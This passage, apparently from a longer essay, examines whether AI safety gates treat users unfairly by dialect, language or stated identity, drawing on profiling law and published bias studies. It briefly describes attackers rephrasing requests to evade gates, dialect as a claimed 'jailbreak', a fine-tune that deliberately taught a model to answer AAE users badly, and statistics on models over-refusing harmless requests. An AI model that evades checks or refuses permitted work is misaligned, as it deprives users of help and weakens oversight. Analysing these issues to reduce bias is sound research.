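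In *Against Prediction* (2007), the legal theorist Bernard Harcourt argued that profiling can increase the crime it is meant to reduce. Suppose that group A has 200,000 people, 10% of whom offend, and group B has 800,000, 5% of whom offend, for a total of 60,000 offenders. The police then move some of their searches from B to A. If offending falls to 9% in A but rises to 5.5% in B because its members now face less risk of being searched, the total rises to 62,000. Profiling increases crime whenever the number of offenders rises more in the group searched less than it falls in the group searched more.

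Harcourt also described a "ratchet". If the police search one group more, they catch more of its offenders, and the resulting arrest records seem to justify even more searches. He recommended random searches as the default.

A defender of profiling would reply that the argument about total crime depends on how strongly each group responds to the risk of being searched. If the watched group responds at least as strongly as the other, moving searches towards it need not increase crime and may reduce it. Researchers rarely have good measurements of these responses. Deterrence is also irrelevant when the aim is to intercept someone whom no risk of being caught would deter. The ratchet is a problem with the data, and the police could limit it by searching some people at random and estimating offending from those searches.

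Harcourt's argument doesn't transfer directly to AI, because a gate can check every request, so watching one group more closely need not mean watching another less. The fixed-budget problem still arises where human reviewers examine accounts, since their time is limited. The ratchet could also occur if a provider trained its next classifier on past flags without checking whether they were correct.

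An attacker who learned that a gate was more lenient towards polished technical English could also have another AI model rewrite a request in seconds, an option that street offenders mostly don't have. A cue based on style would soon stop working against capable attackers, but it would still count against harmless people who kept writing naturally. This is a stronger objection to using dialect than Harcourt's argument, because it doesn't depend on how groups respond to deterrence.

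### How well the standard fits an AI gate

The requirement for facts about the individual carries over best. A request is something the user did, so it is better evidence about that user than presence at a bus stop. But a very large number of innocent people may ask about the same subject, such as software exploits. In *Brignoni-Ponce*, the Court looked for more specific facts, such as a driver's behaviour or a heavily loaded car. For an AI system, comparable facts would include a named target who has not given permission or a request for help hiding stolen data, but not the user's grammar.

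An officer must also be able to explain the stop to a judge. A probe that produces only a score doesn't provide such an explanation. OpenAI's safety reasoner could in principle record which category of its written taxonomy led to a block, but the New York forms suggest that such records can become a formality. A model's explanation of its own decision may also misidentify the cause, so an auditor would learn more by changing only the dialect of a request and checking whether the decision changes.

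The principle that weak evidence justifies only a small intrusion supports switching a suspected user to a weaker model before suspending their account. An important difference, however, is that a police stop is supposed to resolve the suspicion. McFadden knew within minutes whether the men were armed, and Kavanaugh's defence of immigration stops relied on innocent people soon going free. Blocking a request usually reveals nothing more about the user, and the same person, such as a penetration tester who needs the stronger model, may be blocked day after day.

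Later review is less independent for AI than for policing, because the provider usually reviews its own decisions, while a judge is independent of the police. But it could also cover more mistakes, because a provider that keeps logs can sample from all of its flags, whereas mistaken police stops rarely reach a court.

The first stage of a gate is closer to airport screening than to a police stop. Courts allow airport screening without individual suspicion partly because every passenger goes through it. A classifier that scans all traffic for dangerous subjects works in much the same way. The system becomes comparable to a police stop when it selects particular users for worse service.

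### Which laws bind providers

The reasonable-suspicion rule comes from the Fourth Amendment, which, like the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, binds the government but not private AI providers. A court might apply these protections to a company that screened users as an instrument of the government. The export controls of June 2026, which required Anthropic to exclude foreign nationals from two models, brought it closer to that role than its ordinary safeguards do.

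Some American civil rights laws cover private companies. Section 1981 of Title 42 of the US Code prohibits racial discrimination in making and enforcing contracts, which could include a paid subscription. A plaintiff must prove intentional discrimination and, since a 2020 Supreme Court decision, that she would not have suffered the loss if not for her race. Title II of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers public accommodations such as hotels and restaurants, and courts have been reluctant to extend it to purely online services.

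California's Unruh Civil Rights Act may be a better fit. It applies to all businesses, including online ones, and its protected characteristics include race, national origin, citizenship and primary language. A provider that deliberately set a lower threshold for suspicion for Spanish speakers in California would risk breaking it. But the act generally requires intentional discrimination and does not oblige businesses to offer services in languages other than English. A neutral classifier that unintentionally flagged Spanish more often would be hard to challenge under it.

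European Union law also covers unintended effects. Under the Racial Equality Directive of 2000, companies that offer goods or services to the public may not discriminate by racial or ethnic origin. A neutral practice that puts an ethnic group at a particular disadvantage is also unlawful unless it is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim. Once a claimant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the company must prove that it did not discriminate. EU rules on audits and data access might help a claimant find such facts.

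The EU's Court of Justice has applied the directive to a private company's suspicion of its customers. In *CHEZ Razpredelenie Bulgaria* (2015), an electricity company placed meters six or seven metres above the ground in a mainly Roma district, supposedly to prevent tampering, but at about 1.7 metres elsewhere. The Court held that this would be direct discrimination if the company had acted for reasons related to ethnic origin. Otherwise, the company would still have to show that no less burdensome measure would work. The claimant, a shopkeeper, was not Roma but suffered the same disadvantage as her neighbours.

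In *Jyske Finans* (2017), by contrast, the Court found no ethnic discrimination when a Danish lender, citing money-laundering rules, demanded extra proof of identity from a customer because he was born in Bosnia and Herzegovina. The Court reasoned that country of birth alone does not establish ethnic origin. A gate that wrongly flagged a dialect closely tied to one ethnic group would therefore be easier to challenge than one that wrongly flagged second-language English, whose writers come from many groups. The directive does not cover differences in treatment based on nationality. Neither the directive nor the American laws described here cover discrimination by profession, so a virologist or penetration tester whom a gate keeps blocking would have no claim under them on that ground.

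## Dialect and second-language English

A gate can react to a user's dialect even if nobody designed it to. Dialect can influence the text a model learns from, the people who label examples as harmful, the reward models that shape the main model's replies, and the final classifier. Most studies of these stages use African American English (AAE), and they have found effects in both directions. Some systems flag harmless AAE more often than harmless standard English, while others miss harmful AAE more often than harmful standard English.

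### Skewed training text

Training data for language models contains little African American English (AAE). Haq and Saldías cite 2025 research by Nicholas Deas and colleagues, who found AAE in only 0.007% to 0.18% of documents in major training collections. Automated filters meant to remove low-quality or toxic text also removed AAE disproportionately.

Elle (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, tested nine open models on the same reasoning problems in AAE and standard English, and AAE was harder for all nine to predict. Perplexity, a measure of how much a text surprises a model, was on average about 1.75 times as high for AAE. AAE tweets were still close in meaning to their standard English versions. A separate model that compares texts by meaning scored their similarity at 0.92 out of 1, against 0.41 for unrelated texts.

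Elle also found that a simple classifier could use a model's internal states to identify which variety the input was written in, with at least 99% accuracy. Anthropic's first-stage cybersecurity probe also uses internal states, so it could in principle learn a correlation between dialect and harm from its training examples, though Elle did not test any safety probes.

Kim and colleagues trained a small filter of the same design as NSFW-T on standard English alone and tested it on five other varieties. Its overall accuracy was 95%, but its false positive rates in the five varieties differed from the standard English rate by an average of 11.5 percentage points. When the five varieties together made up 0.5% of the training data, the average gap was 5.2 points, and at 1% it almost vanished. The results varied widely between training runs, and the task was easy enough for the better filters to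 score nearly 100%, so a real gate might need much more than 1%. The experiment still shows that missing data can cause a disparity even when every label is correct.

A model can also learn an association with dialect directly. *Do LLMs condition safety behaviour on dialect* reports a small test of an open model, Qwen2.5-14B, whose answers initially scored almost the same in AAE and standard English. The experimenter then trained it on about 7,000 medical questions, pairing those in AAE with bad advice and those in standard English with good advice. Afterward, the model gave worse answers to AAE requests on other subjects too. This correlation was deliberate, but a provider could introduce a weaker one by accident.

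### Annotators who misread a dialect

Many classifiers learn from examples that people have labelled, so they can learn the labellers' mistakes. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) found that annotators of widely used tweet collections had marked African American English (AAE) as offensive disproportionately often. A classifier trained on one collection flagged 46% of inoffensive AAE tweets as offensive, compared with 9% of inoffensive tweets in English more typical of white users.

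They then asked new annotators to rate AAE tweets, and those who were told the likely dialect were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive. This suggests that the original annotators had misread some of the tweets. Sabadin and colleagues describe two later results that support this explanation. Davidson and colleagues found racial bias in classifiers trained on each of five Twitter collections. In 2022, Sap and colleagues reported that annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate AAE as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. A classifier trained on such annotators' labels would learn to flag harmless messages from Black users and overlook abuse aimed at those users.

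Biased labels can also conceal the disparity they cause. Suppose annotators mislabel 100 of 1,000 harmless AAE messages as harmful, and a classifier learns to flag those 100 plus ten of the other 900. Its false positive rate is 10 out of 900, or 1.1%, when measured against the annotators' labels, but its true rate is 110 out of 1,000, or 11%.

*Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) reduces this problem by relying on African American annotators fluent in AAE. By the study's labels, SpanEmo, a popular emotion-recognition model, had a false positive rate for anger of 60% on AAE tweets and 25% on general American English. Anger is different from an intention to cause harm, but a gate that counted hostile language as a warning sign could make the same error.

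Developers also use language models as annotators, but this doesn't remove the problem. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) gave 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, the same 20 messages in both varieties. Eighteen models called the AAE versions toxic more often, and all 19 judged them angrier. The average toxicity gap was 9.1 percentage points, or about two of the 20 messages. Twenty messages is a small sample, but the agreement between models from nine organisations makes a fluke less likely.

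Törnberg's results also suggest that tests using names could miss a bias against dialect. All 19 models rated people with typically Black names as more employable than people with typically white names, but they rated writers of African American English as less employable than writers of standard English. Developers may have corrected the bias based on names, which is the easiest to check.

### Judgments of criminality

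In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024), Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues tested how language models judge speakers, which is closer to inferring intent than judging whether a text is toxic. They gave the models, the newest of which was GPT-4, a text in African American English (AAE) or standard English and asked about the person who had produced it. In one experiment, the models had to convict or acquit a defendant of an unspecified crime based only on a statement unrelated to the crime. They convicted 68.7% of the time when the statement was in AAE and 62.1% when it was in standard English. In a second experiment, about a first-degree murder, they chose the death penalty over life imprisonment in 27.7% of AAE cases and 22.8% of standard English cases.

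Because the models had no relevant evidence, dialect could influence them more than it would a system that screens actual requests. A request for ransomware is incriminating in any dialect, so the experiment is most relevant to ambiguous requests such as "How can I get in?", whose wording does not reveal the purpose.

Newer models still make similar associations. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, had three models rate 2,019 pairs of tweets on 12 traits. The models tended to rate the African American English (AAE) versions as more aggressive and less intelligent, polite and articulate. The differences generally grew when a model saw both versions together, though not consistently across Llama models. A gate normally scores one request at a time, so the smaller differences from separate ratings are a better guide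 to its behaviour. The larger differences from side-by-side ratings could matter if a provider asked a model to rank accounts for review.

Hofmann and colleagues found that models expressed more favourable stereotypes when a prompt mentioned race openly, but Kondapally and colleagues found that dialect labels made the bias worse. A provider therefore can't assume that labelling a user's writing as AAE would make a gate fairer, even though similar information helped human annotators.

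### Reward models

During training, a reward model scores replies and the main model learns to produce the kind that score well, so reward models affect the main model's replies, including its refusals. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) took 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse reply, and used grammar and spelling rules to translate them into African American English (AAE). They checked how often 17 reward models gave the better reply a higher score. All 17 were less accurate in AAE, by four percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12.

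Some errors made the models less protective. One reward model preferred a refusal when asked for a partner's iPhone PIN in standard English, but preferred a reply that gave a PIN when the prompt was "What my partner iPhone PIN?" Another model became more restrictive. When asked where to euthanise a sick dog, it preferred a sympathetic referral to a vet if the replies were in standard English, but a flat refusal if they were in AAE. The question was the same both times, so the dialect of the replies must have changed the choice.

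A separate test weakens the claim that reward models score text lower simply because it is in AAE. On 2,365 pairs containing AAE written or spoken by people, six of the 17 models scored standard English higher, nine scored AAE higher and two showed no significant difference. These texts came mostly from social media and had no prompts, so they were unlike the material that reward models usually score. The machine translations had the right format but may have sounded unnatural.

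Elle later tested ten reward models on reasoning problems, changing only the dialect of the question. Eight had a significant preference, but its direction depended on the task. On average, the models scored answers higher when algorithm problems were in standard English and when logic and planning problems were in AAE, though all the differences were small. Training with such models would probably make a chatbot's treatment of AAE less predictable, but not uniformly more suspicious.

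### Paired tests of safety filters

The most direct evidence comes from giving a filter the same request in two varieties of English. Kim and colleagues did this with three text-prompt filters, using 2,400 harmless prompts and 2,216 harmful ones. Two of the filters, LatentGuard and NSFW-T, are research tools for image generators, and the third is the moderation service OpenAI offers to developers.

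| Filter | Harmless prompts flagged, standard English | Harmless prompts flagged, AAE | Harmful prompts caught, standard English | Harmful prompts caught, AAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSFW-T | 15.6% | 32.4% | 71.6% | 88.1% |
| LatentGuard | 3.8% | 8.1% | 37.3% | 52.4% |
| OpenAI moderation | 0.2% | 0.1% | 30.0% | 26.9% |

NSFW-T and LatentGuard caught more harmful prompts in AAE than in standard English but wrongly flagged more harmless ones, much as if they had lowered their thresholds for AAE. A flag was also weaker evidence of harm in AAE. NSFW-T was 4.6 times as likely to flag a harmful prompt as a harmless one in standard English, but only 2.7 times as likely in AAE. For LatentGuard, the ratio fell from 9.8 to 6.5. If equal shares of AAE and standard English prompts were harmful, a smaller share of the prompts each filter flagged would be harmful in AAE.

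The typo experiment suggested that dialect features caused NSFW-T's reaction, but its results for LatentGuard are less clear. Misspellings raised LatentGuard's false positive rate by 3.1 points, while AAE raised it by 4.3. Most of the increase for AAE could therefore be a reaction to any unusual text.

OpenAI's service had no significant increase in false positives, but the test could easily have missed one. The service flagged only about five of the 2,400 harmless prompts in standard English. If it had flagged those same five in African American English (AAE) plus five more, the increase would still not have been statistically significant. The harmless prompts were also descriptions of everyday photographs, which few filters would flag. A filter with a low threshold makes most of its mistakes on borderline requests, and these prompts provide little evidence about how it handles them.

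Results for one dialect don't carry over to others. NSFW-T flagged harmless Indian English about as often as standard English, and it flagged harmless Jamaican English 7.5 points less often. OpenAI's service missed more harmful prompts in Jamaican English than in any other variety tested, with a detection rate 4.6 points lower than for standard English.

The translations are a weakness of the study, because GPT-5.4 wrote them and native speakers did not check them. Chicano English produced the largest increase in false positives for NSFW-T, but its harmless prompts were also the least similar to their originals. A prompt and its Chicano English version had a similarity score of only 0.61, compared with 0.56 for two different standard English prompts from the same category. It is reassuring that a second model translated the prompts back into standard English with little change in meaning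 or toxicity, but the low similarity scores are a reason to treat the exact size of the increase with caution.

Researchers can make such translations easier to check. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) builds 14,440 AAE prompts from 546 separately translated parts, few enough for a person to review them all. This works for questions that follow a template but would be harder to apply to the varied messages that gates receive.

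### Dialect and stated identity

Haq and Saldías conclude from their sentence-completion experiment that dialect works as a "jailbreak". They used 2,219 fragments from Wikipedia about gender, race, religion and politics, and gave every fragment to Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3-VL-8B under six conditions, which produced about 26,600 replies. In three conditions, the user claimed to be a male sales executive who was Black, white or Singaporean. In the other three, the user gave no biography and wrote the instruction in African American English, Singlish (the colloquial English of Singapore) or standard English.

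Qwen never refused, so the findings on refusals concern only Gemma. The counts below cover 2,201 replies per condition.

| Condition | Explicit refusals | Evasions | Total share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black biography | 7 | 630 | 28.9% |
| White biography | 15 | 440 | 20.7% |
| Singaporean biography | 6 | 408 | 18.8% |
| AAE, no biography | 3 | 116 | 5.4% |
| Standard English, no biography | 5 | 95 | 4.5% |
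| Singlish, no biography | 2 | 16 | 0.8% |

AAE drew far fewer refusals than a Black biography, but so did standard English without a biography. The effect of dialect is better measured by comparing the conditions without a biography, where AAE produced slightly more refusals and evasions than standard English (119 against 100). That difference could easily be chance, since the p-value is about 0.19 if the replies are treated as independent. The results therefore provide no evidence that AAE got users past Gemma's safeguards.

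Haq and Saldías's statistical model obscures this. It groups standard English without a biography with AAE and Singlish as "implicit", then compares that group with the three biographies. The resulting 99.88% fall in the odds of refusal mostly measures the effect of leaving out the biography.

Singlish did reduce the total from 100 to 18, but almost all of that drop was in evasions. Explicit refusals fell only from five to two. The Singlish instruction asked for "one short sentence answer", while the standard English one asked for a "response to this prompt", which may have given Gemma less guidance on what to do with half a sentence. The AAE instruction contained the garbled phrase "hit with a me a quick", which is not a feature of AAE. Because every request in a given variety used the same instruction, the study cannot separate the effect of the dialect from that of the instruction's wording,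 even with thousands of replies.

Haq and Saldías also report that replies to dialect were less sanitised. They were slightly more negative about the people or groups they described than replies to standard English without a biography, by 0.006 for AAE and 0.016 for Singlish on a measure that compares each reply with the original Wikipedia text. Those differences are too small to suggest that the safeguards had collapsed. Completing a sentence from Wikipedia is a poor test of suspicion, since hardly anyone would ask for that to cause harm.

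The effect of stated race is better supported. The Black and white biographies differed by one word, yet the failure rate was 8.3 points higher with the Black biography. This result concerns what users say about themselves, so it is not evidence about dialect.

### Second-language English

The best-known result on second-language writing concerns software that tries to detect AI-written text. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) tested seven detectors on 91 essays for the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors wrongly classified 61% of the TOEFL essays as AI-written, compared with about 5% of the American ones.

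Many of the detectors treated low perplexity, meaning predictable wording, as a sign of AI writing, and people with a limited English vocabulary tend to choose predictable words. Liang and colleagues tested this explanation by having ChatGPT change the essays' vocabulary. The false positive rate fell to 12% for the TOEFL essays after it made their wording richer, and rose to 57% for the American essays after it simplified theirs.

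A later study shows that this bias is avoidable. Jiang, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting ChatGPT-generated essays in a large-scale writing assessment*, trained detectors on essays from the GRE, a graduate school admissions exam, and found no evidence of bias against non-native speakers. Their detectors were trained and tested on the same kind of essay, whereas Liang and colleagues tested general-purpose tools. This fits Kim and colleagues' finding that a filter's errors depend heavily on the varieties of English in its training data.

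AI-text detectors look for machine authorship rather than malicious intent, so the 61% figure doesn't measure how often a gate flags people writing in a second language. The mechanism may not carry over to a gate either. AAE has higher perplexity than standard English in Elle's tests, so a detector that flags low perplexity should, if anything, flag it less. A gate that reacted to unusual text would instead flag AAE more and simple second-language prose less.

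A gate might more plausibly flag requests from second-language speakers as suspicious when the speakers lack technical vocabulary. Someone who doesn't know the phrase "reset a password" may ask how to "enter" or "open" a laptop, which could equally describe breaking into one. Native speakers without technical training also lack this vocabulary.

Whether gates suspect second-language writers more often is unknown, because none of the paired tests described here examines it. Indian English and Singlish are established varieties with their own rules, and many people grow up speaking them, so tests of these varieties cannot substitute for tests of adult learners' English. Other experiments give the model a biography saying that the user speaks poor English. These measure how the model responds to that statement, which may differ from how it responds to second-language writing.

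### More suspicion or weaker protection

Dialect can raise or lower suspicion, depending on the component. NSFW-T and most of the models Törnberg used as annotators judged AAE more harshly, while OpenAI's moderation service missed harmful content more often when it was written in AAE. The reward models made mistakes in both directions, and unmodified Qwen2.5-14B showed no clear difference. None of these studies tested the gates on Fable or Astra, so they show that such a disparity is possible, but not its size or direction in the leading chatbots.

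The results are probably mixed because classifiers learn different shortcuts. A classifier that has seen a dialect mainly in harmful examples may treat the dialect itself as a sign of harm, while one that has learned to recognise harm by its usual standard English wording may miss the same content in a dialect. Current gates combine several components, so a user could encounter both errors. For example, a topic filter might block a harmless question, and the main model might later fail to give a warning that it would have given if the user had written in standard English.

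Weaker protection is also a disparity, even when it means the user gets more answers, because many safeguards exist for the user's own benefit. When Mire and colleagues asked for help interpreting blood test results, one reward model preferred a reply that recommended seeing a health professional when the replies were in standard English, but one that cheerfully offered to read the results when they were in AAE. In services where people message each other, a classifier that misses threats written in AAE leaves the recipients unprotected, many of whom will be AAE speakers themselves.

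Reducing one kind of error can increase the other. If a provider found attackers using AAE to evade its gate, it might lower the threshold for flagging text that resembled AAE, which would catch more attacks but also flag more harmless users. Sabadin and colleagues therefore argue for measuring missed attacks and false flags together. To serve AAE speakers better, a gate must get better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones in AAE, which changing the threshold alone cannot achieve.

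## Languages other than English

African American English shares most of its vocabulary with the standard English in a gate's training data, but Hindi and Arabic share very little, so the gate needs some way to apply what it has learned in English to those languages.

Some systems translate the request into English and run an English classifier on the result, so the classifier also acts on translation errors. In 2017, a Palestinian construction worker posted a photo of himself beside a bulldozer on Facebook, with a caption that meant "good morning" in Arabic. Facebook's software translated it into Hebrew as "attack them", and Israeli police arrested him. According to the newspaper Haaretz, no Arabic-speaking officer had read the post before the arrest. The police released him within hours. Translation software is far better now, but it still has to choose one English word where the original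 has several meanings.

Other systems classify the original text. A model that has learned many languages tends to represent sentences with the same meaning by similar numbers, so a classifier trained on English can recognise some requests in other languages. *CREST* (2025) extends this approach to 100 languages. It groups them by similarity, picks one or two languages with plentiful data from each group, 13 in total, and trains a classifier on examples translated into them. For the other 87, the classifier depends on their similarity to these 13.

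As with dialects, limited training data can make a gate miss harmful requests in a language or treat its ordinary words as warning signs. Sabadin and colleagues found both problems in the simplest system they tested, a list of keywords. In languages where it flagged more harmless messages, it tended to miss less hate (a correlation of −0.91). Its ability to distinguish hateful from harmless messages was close to chance in every language, so better coverage of a language mostly replaced one error with the other.

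### What a single accuracy figure hides

Suppose a developer tests a gate on 500 harmful and 500 harmless requests in each of two languages.

| | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests missed | 90 (18%) | 10 (2%) |
| Harmless requests flagged | 10 (2%) | 90 (18%) |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| F1 score | 0.89 | 0.91 |

Accuracy is the same in both languages, although harmless users are nine times as likely to be flagged in language B as in language A. The F1 score, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of harmful requests caught, is slightly better for B. The difference in false flags would matter much more in real traffic, where nearly all requests are harmless. Out of every million harmless requests in each language, the gate would flag 20,000 in A and 180,000 in B.

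### Tests of multilingual guards

Guards are classifiers that developers can download and place around a chatbot. Many multilingual tests of guards present F1 as their main result, but some also report false positives. *BabelSafe* (2026), which compares 11 existing guards, reports the false positive rate separately from the share of harmful requests caught.

*Exstill* (2026) introduces Polyglot-DC2-Guard, which scored within a point of Qwen3Guard-Gen-4B, a guard from the Chinese company Alibaba, at detecting harm. But on one measure of false alarms, the new guard flagged 9.8% of items, less than half the rate of Qwen3Guard-Gen-4B. The rates for OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard and two Qwen3Guard models ranged from 17.8% to 29.2%. The new guard's developers ran the comparison themselves. Their harm scores also count a middle category, "controversial", as safe or unsafe depending on which gives the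 better result on each benchmark, whereas a guard in actual use would need one fixed setting.

Sabadin and colleagues tested 55 combinations of system and language, and in every one the system either flagged at least 20% of the harmless cases or missed at least 20% of the implicit hate. A multilingual toxicity classifier flagged between 39% and 62% of harmless cases, depending on the language, and missed between 19% and 54% of the hate. These rates are much higher than ordinary users would face, because the harmless cases were chosen to resemble hate. They included people arguing against hateful remarks and members of a group reclaiming a slur. Three of the five systems were guards designed to judge requests to a chatbot, so detecting hate speech was outside their intended task.

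Another weakness of most multilingual guard tests is that they are translated from English. PolyGuardPrompts, a common benchmark in 17 languages, is a translation of an English test. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) reports that its smaller guard scored 86.1 on both PolyGuardPrompts and an internal test, and presents the agreement as reassuring. But the internal test is also translated from English, so neither test can show much about how a guard handles local slang or words with no close English equivalent.

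The labels can be wrong too. *HaloGuard 1.0* found that an English benchmark had labelled many harmless prompts as harmful. A guard that correctly allows those prompts is marked as missing harmful ones, so a developer who tuned it for a higher score would teach it to flag harmless users. Translating the benchmark would copy these mistakes into each new language.

*MrGuard* (2025) measures consistency, meaning how often a guard gives the same verdict on an English prompt and its translation. This would be a useful first check for disparity, since a harmless request should pass in both languages. But a guard that flagged everything would be perfectly consistent, and low consistency doesn't show which language the mistakes are in.

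### The language of the written policy

Some guards read a written policy with each judgment, so the policy's language could also affect their verdicts. *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails*, by the Mozilla Foundation's AI company Mozilla.ai, tested this with 30 questions that asylum seekers or the officials interviewing them might ask, each in English and Farsi. Three chatbots gave a total of 180 answers. Three guards then judged every answer against an English policy and a Farsi policy with the same meaning.

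Glider, which scores answers from 0 to 4, changed its score by at least two points in 78 of the 180 cases when only the policy's language changed. FlowJudge did so in only three, but its stability is less impressive because it gave nearly everything a high score. A guard based on OpenAI's small GPT-5-nano model, which accepts or rejects an answer, reversed its verdict in about 27 cases.

Some of these changes may be random. Mozilla.ai ran Glider and FlowJudge only once, and it does not report how often a guard changed its verdict when the policy stayed in the same language. Glider's average scores were lower under the Farsi policy in five of six comparisons, which suggests that language affected its scores.

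GPT-5-nano showed no consistent bias against Farsi. Under the English policy, it rejected 18 of 90 English answers and 11 of 90 Farsi ones. Under the Farsi policy, it rejected 7 English answers and 13 Farsi ones. A bilingual reviewer would have rejected 2 English answers and 5 Farsi ones. Translating a policy into the user's language may therefore not make the verdicts fairer, even if it seems to.

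The guards judged the chatbots' answers, partly on qualities such as tone and practicality, so most of the rejections had nothing to do with malice. In one case that came close to suspicion of the user, an asylum seeker asked in Farsi whether they could resist Croatian authorities' demand to unlock their phone, and mentioned buying a new one. GPT-5-nano rejected the answer for describing ways to evade law enforcement. Mozilla.ai found that GPT-5-nano sometimes confused the user's question with the chatbot's answer, especially in Farsi, so the user's words could count against the answer.

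### Refusals by language in Claude

Anthropic published refusal rates by language for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. It tested the model on clearly harmful requests and on harmless requests about sensitive subjects.

| Language | Harmless requests refused, Opus 4.5 | Harmless requests refused, Opus 4.6 | Harmful requests answered unsafely, Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.22% | 0.37% | 0.89% |
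| Russian | 0.46% | 0.35% | 0.39% |
| French | 0.59% | 0.54% | 0.28% |
| Mandarin Chinese | 0.79% | 0.56% | 0.36% |
| Korean | 0.92% | 0.82% | 0.28% |
| Hindi | 1.49% | 1.06% | 0.22% |
| Arabic | 1.35% | 1.09% | 0.13% |

Opus 4.6 refused harmless requests about three times as often in Arabic and Hindi as in English, a gap of 0.7 percentage points. Anthropic doesn't report margins of error by language, but the margin for all seven languages combined is 0.07 points. If the test was divided equally among the languages, the margin for each would be roughly 0.2 points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

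The model also gave the fewest unsafe answers in Arabic and the most in English. A lower threshold for suspicion in Arabic would produce this pattern, and Anthropic suggests that the model balances caution slightly differently in some languages. The model could also be writing worse Arabic, which would make its answers to harmful requests less useful to the person asking. The gap in refusals is small, at about seven extra per 1,000 sensitive questions. It isn't inevitable, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused no more than 0.14% of harmless requests in any of the seven languages. However, Sonnet 4.5 answered 2.9% of harmful Korean requests unsafely, about twice its English rate.

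The test was also easy. Anthropic wrote a harder set of harmless prompts but ran it only in English. Sonnet 4.5 refused 8.5% of them. Differences between languages could be larger on such prompts.

Anthropic's later system cards for Fable 5, Sonnet 5 and Fable 5.1 cover the same seven languages but combine them into one refusal rate. In Anthropic's September results for Fable 5.1, the model refused none of the harmless requests when it ran without a system prompt (the standing instructions that a product gives a model), so it treated all seven languages equally on that test. With the instructions used on claude.ai, it refused 0.34% of them. For Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports 1.54% on claude.ai. If each language had an equal share of the requests and every refusal were in one language, Sonnet 5's refusal rate in that language would be almost 11%. A split that extreme is unlikely, but a substantial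 gap between languages would still be consistent with the combined figure.

Those two tests left out the production classifiers. Anthropic included the classifiers and the switch to a weaker model when it tested Fable 5 in June, and found a refusal rate of 0.49% on claude.ai. But the test counted requests that Claude declined to engage with. If a classifier sent a harmless Hindi question to Opus 4.8, and Opus answered it, the test would presumably not have recorded a refusal. Switching could therefore be frequent even though the refusal rate was low, and the rate of switching could differ by language.

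The seven languages do not include Spanish, Bengali or Swahili, among many others. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 (2025) reports results in more languages, but those results are for exam questions, which measure knowledge, not over-refusal. A user who gets worse treatment in their own language can try English, but may then face the problems of writing in a second language.

### Arabic and Hebrew on Facebook and Instagram

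The best-documented disparity between languages in a deployed system comes from social media. During the fighting between Israel and Hamas in May 2021, Palestinians complained that Facebook and Instagram were removing their posts. Meta, which owns both, commissioned a review from the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility (BSR), published in 2022 as *Human Rights Due Diligence of Meta's Impacts in Israel and Palestine*.

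BSR found that Meta had wrongly removed more Arabic content than Hebrew content per user, and had more often left up Hebrew content that broke its rules. One reason was that Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew. BSR also thought the classifier was probably less accurate for Palestinian Arabic than for other dialects, because the dialect was less common and reviewers who did not understand it well had mislabeled training data. Sap and colleagues found a similar problem with annotators who misread African American English.

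What users posted may explain part of the difference. Meta bans praise of organisations that the United States designates as terrorist, including Hamas, which governed Gaza at the time. Palestinians discussing local politics were more likely to be affected by that rule. BSR found no intentional bias by Meta, but several kinds of unintentional bias.

Meta agreed to carry out ten of BSR's 21 recommendations in full and four in part, and it built a Hebrew classifier for hostile speech. In October 2023, the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta was not using this classifier on Instagram comments because it had too little data for the classifier to work properly. The newspaper also reported that, after the Hamas attack that month, Meta had begun hiding comments from the Palestinian territories if its system rated them at least 25% likely to be hostile, instead of the usual 80%. Comments that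 the system rated as probably harmless could therefore be hidden. Meta described its measures during the conflict as temporary.

### The word "shaheed"

Meta also treated the Arabic word "shaheed" as praise whenever it referred to someone on the company's list of dangerous individuals, and removed the post. English speakers often translate the word as "martyr". People use it for those who die violently in an attack, but also for victims of crime or accidents, and it is a common given name. Meta believed that the word led to more removals than any other word or phrase on its platforms.

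In March 2024, the Oversight Board, which Meta funds to review its moderation independently, called the rule overbroad in *Referring to Designated Dangerous Individuals as "Shaheed"* because it could apply to news reports and academic discussion. The Board recommended that Meta remove posts calling a designated individual "shaheed" only if they broke another rule or contained a further sign of violence, such as a picture of a weapon, a call to take up arms or a reference to a listed attack. Meta said in July 2024 that it would do this. The new rule resembles what American courts require of an officer, in that a weak cue must be accompanied by more specific facts.

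A gate has even less reason than Meta to act on such a word alone. Meta was concerned that a public post might glorify violence, so the word could itself be the violation. In a private request to a chatbot, the word is at most a clue to what the user wants. Someone who asks for help with a cousin's obituary and calls him a shaheed is asking for something harmless. A chatbot can also ask what the user means or answer only the safe part of a request, whereas a moderator mostly decides whether a post stays up.

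Disparities are harder to discover in private conversations than on social media. Palestinians could see one another's posts disappear, compare them with Hebrew posts that stayed up and complain publicly, which helped bring about the BSR review. A chatbot user sees only their own refusals and would have to ask the same question in another language to learn whether it would be answered.

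## What users say about themselves and what they ask about

Users reveal their background indirectly through dialect and language, but they also state it outright. Someone may mention being a nurse, a Muslim or 19 years old, and a chatbot with a memory feature can carry that detail into later conversations. Researchers test the effect of such details by putting a short biography before a request and comparing the replies when only the biography changes.

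### Early tests with invented biographies

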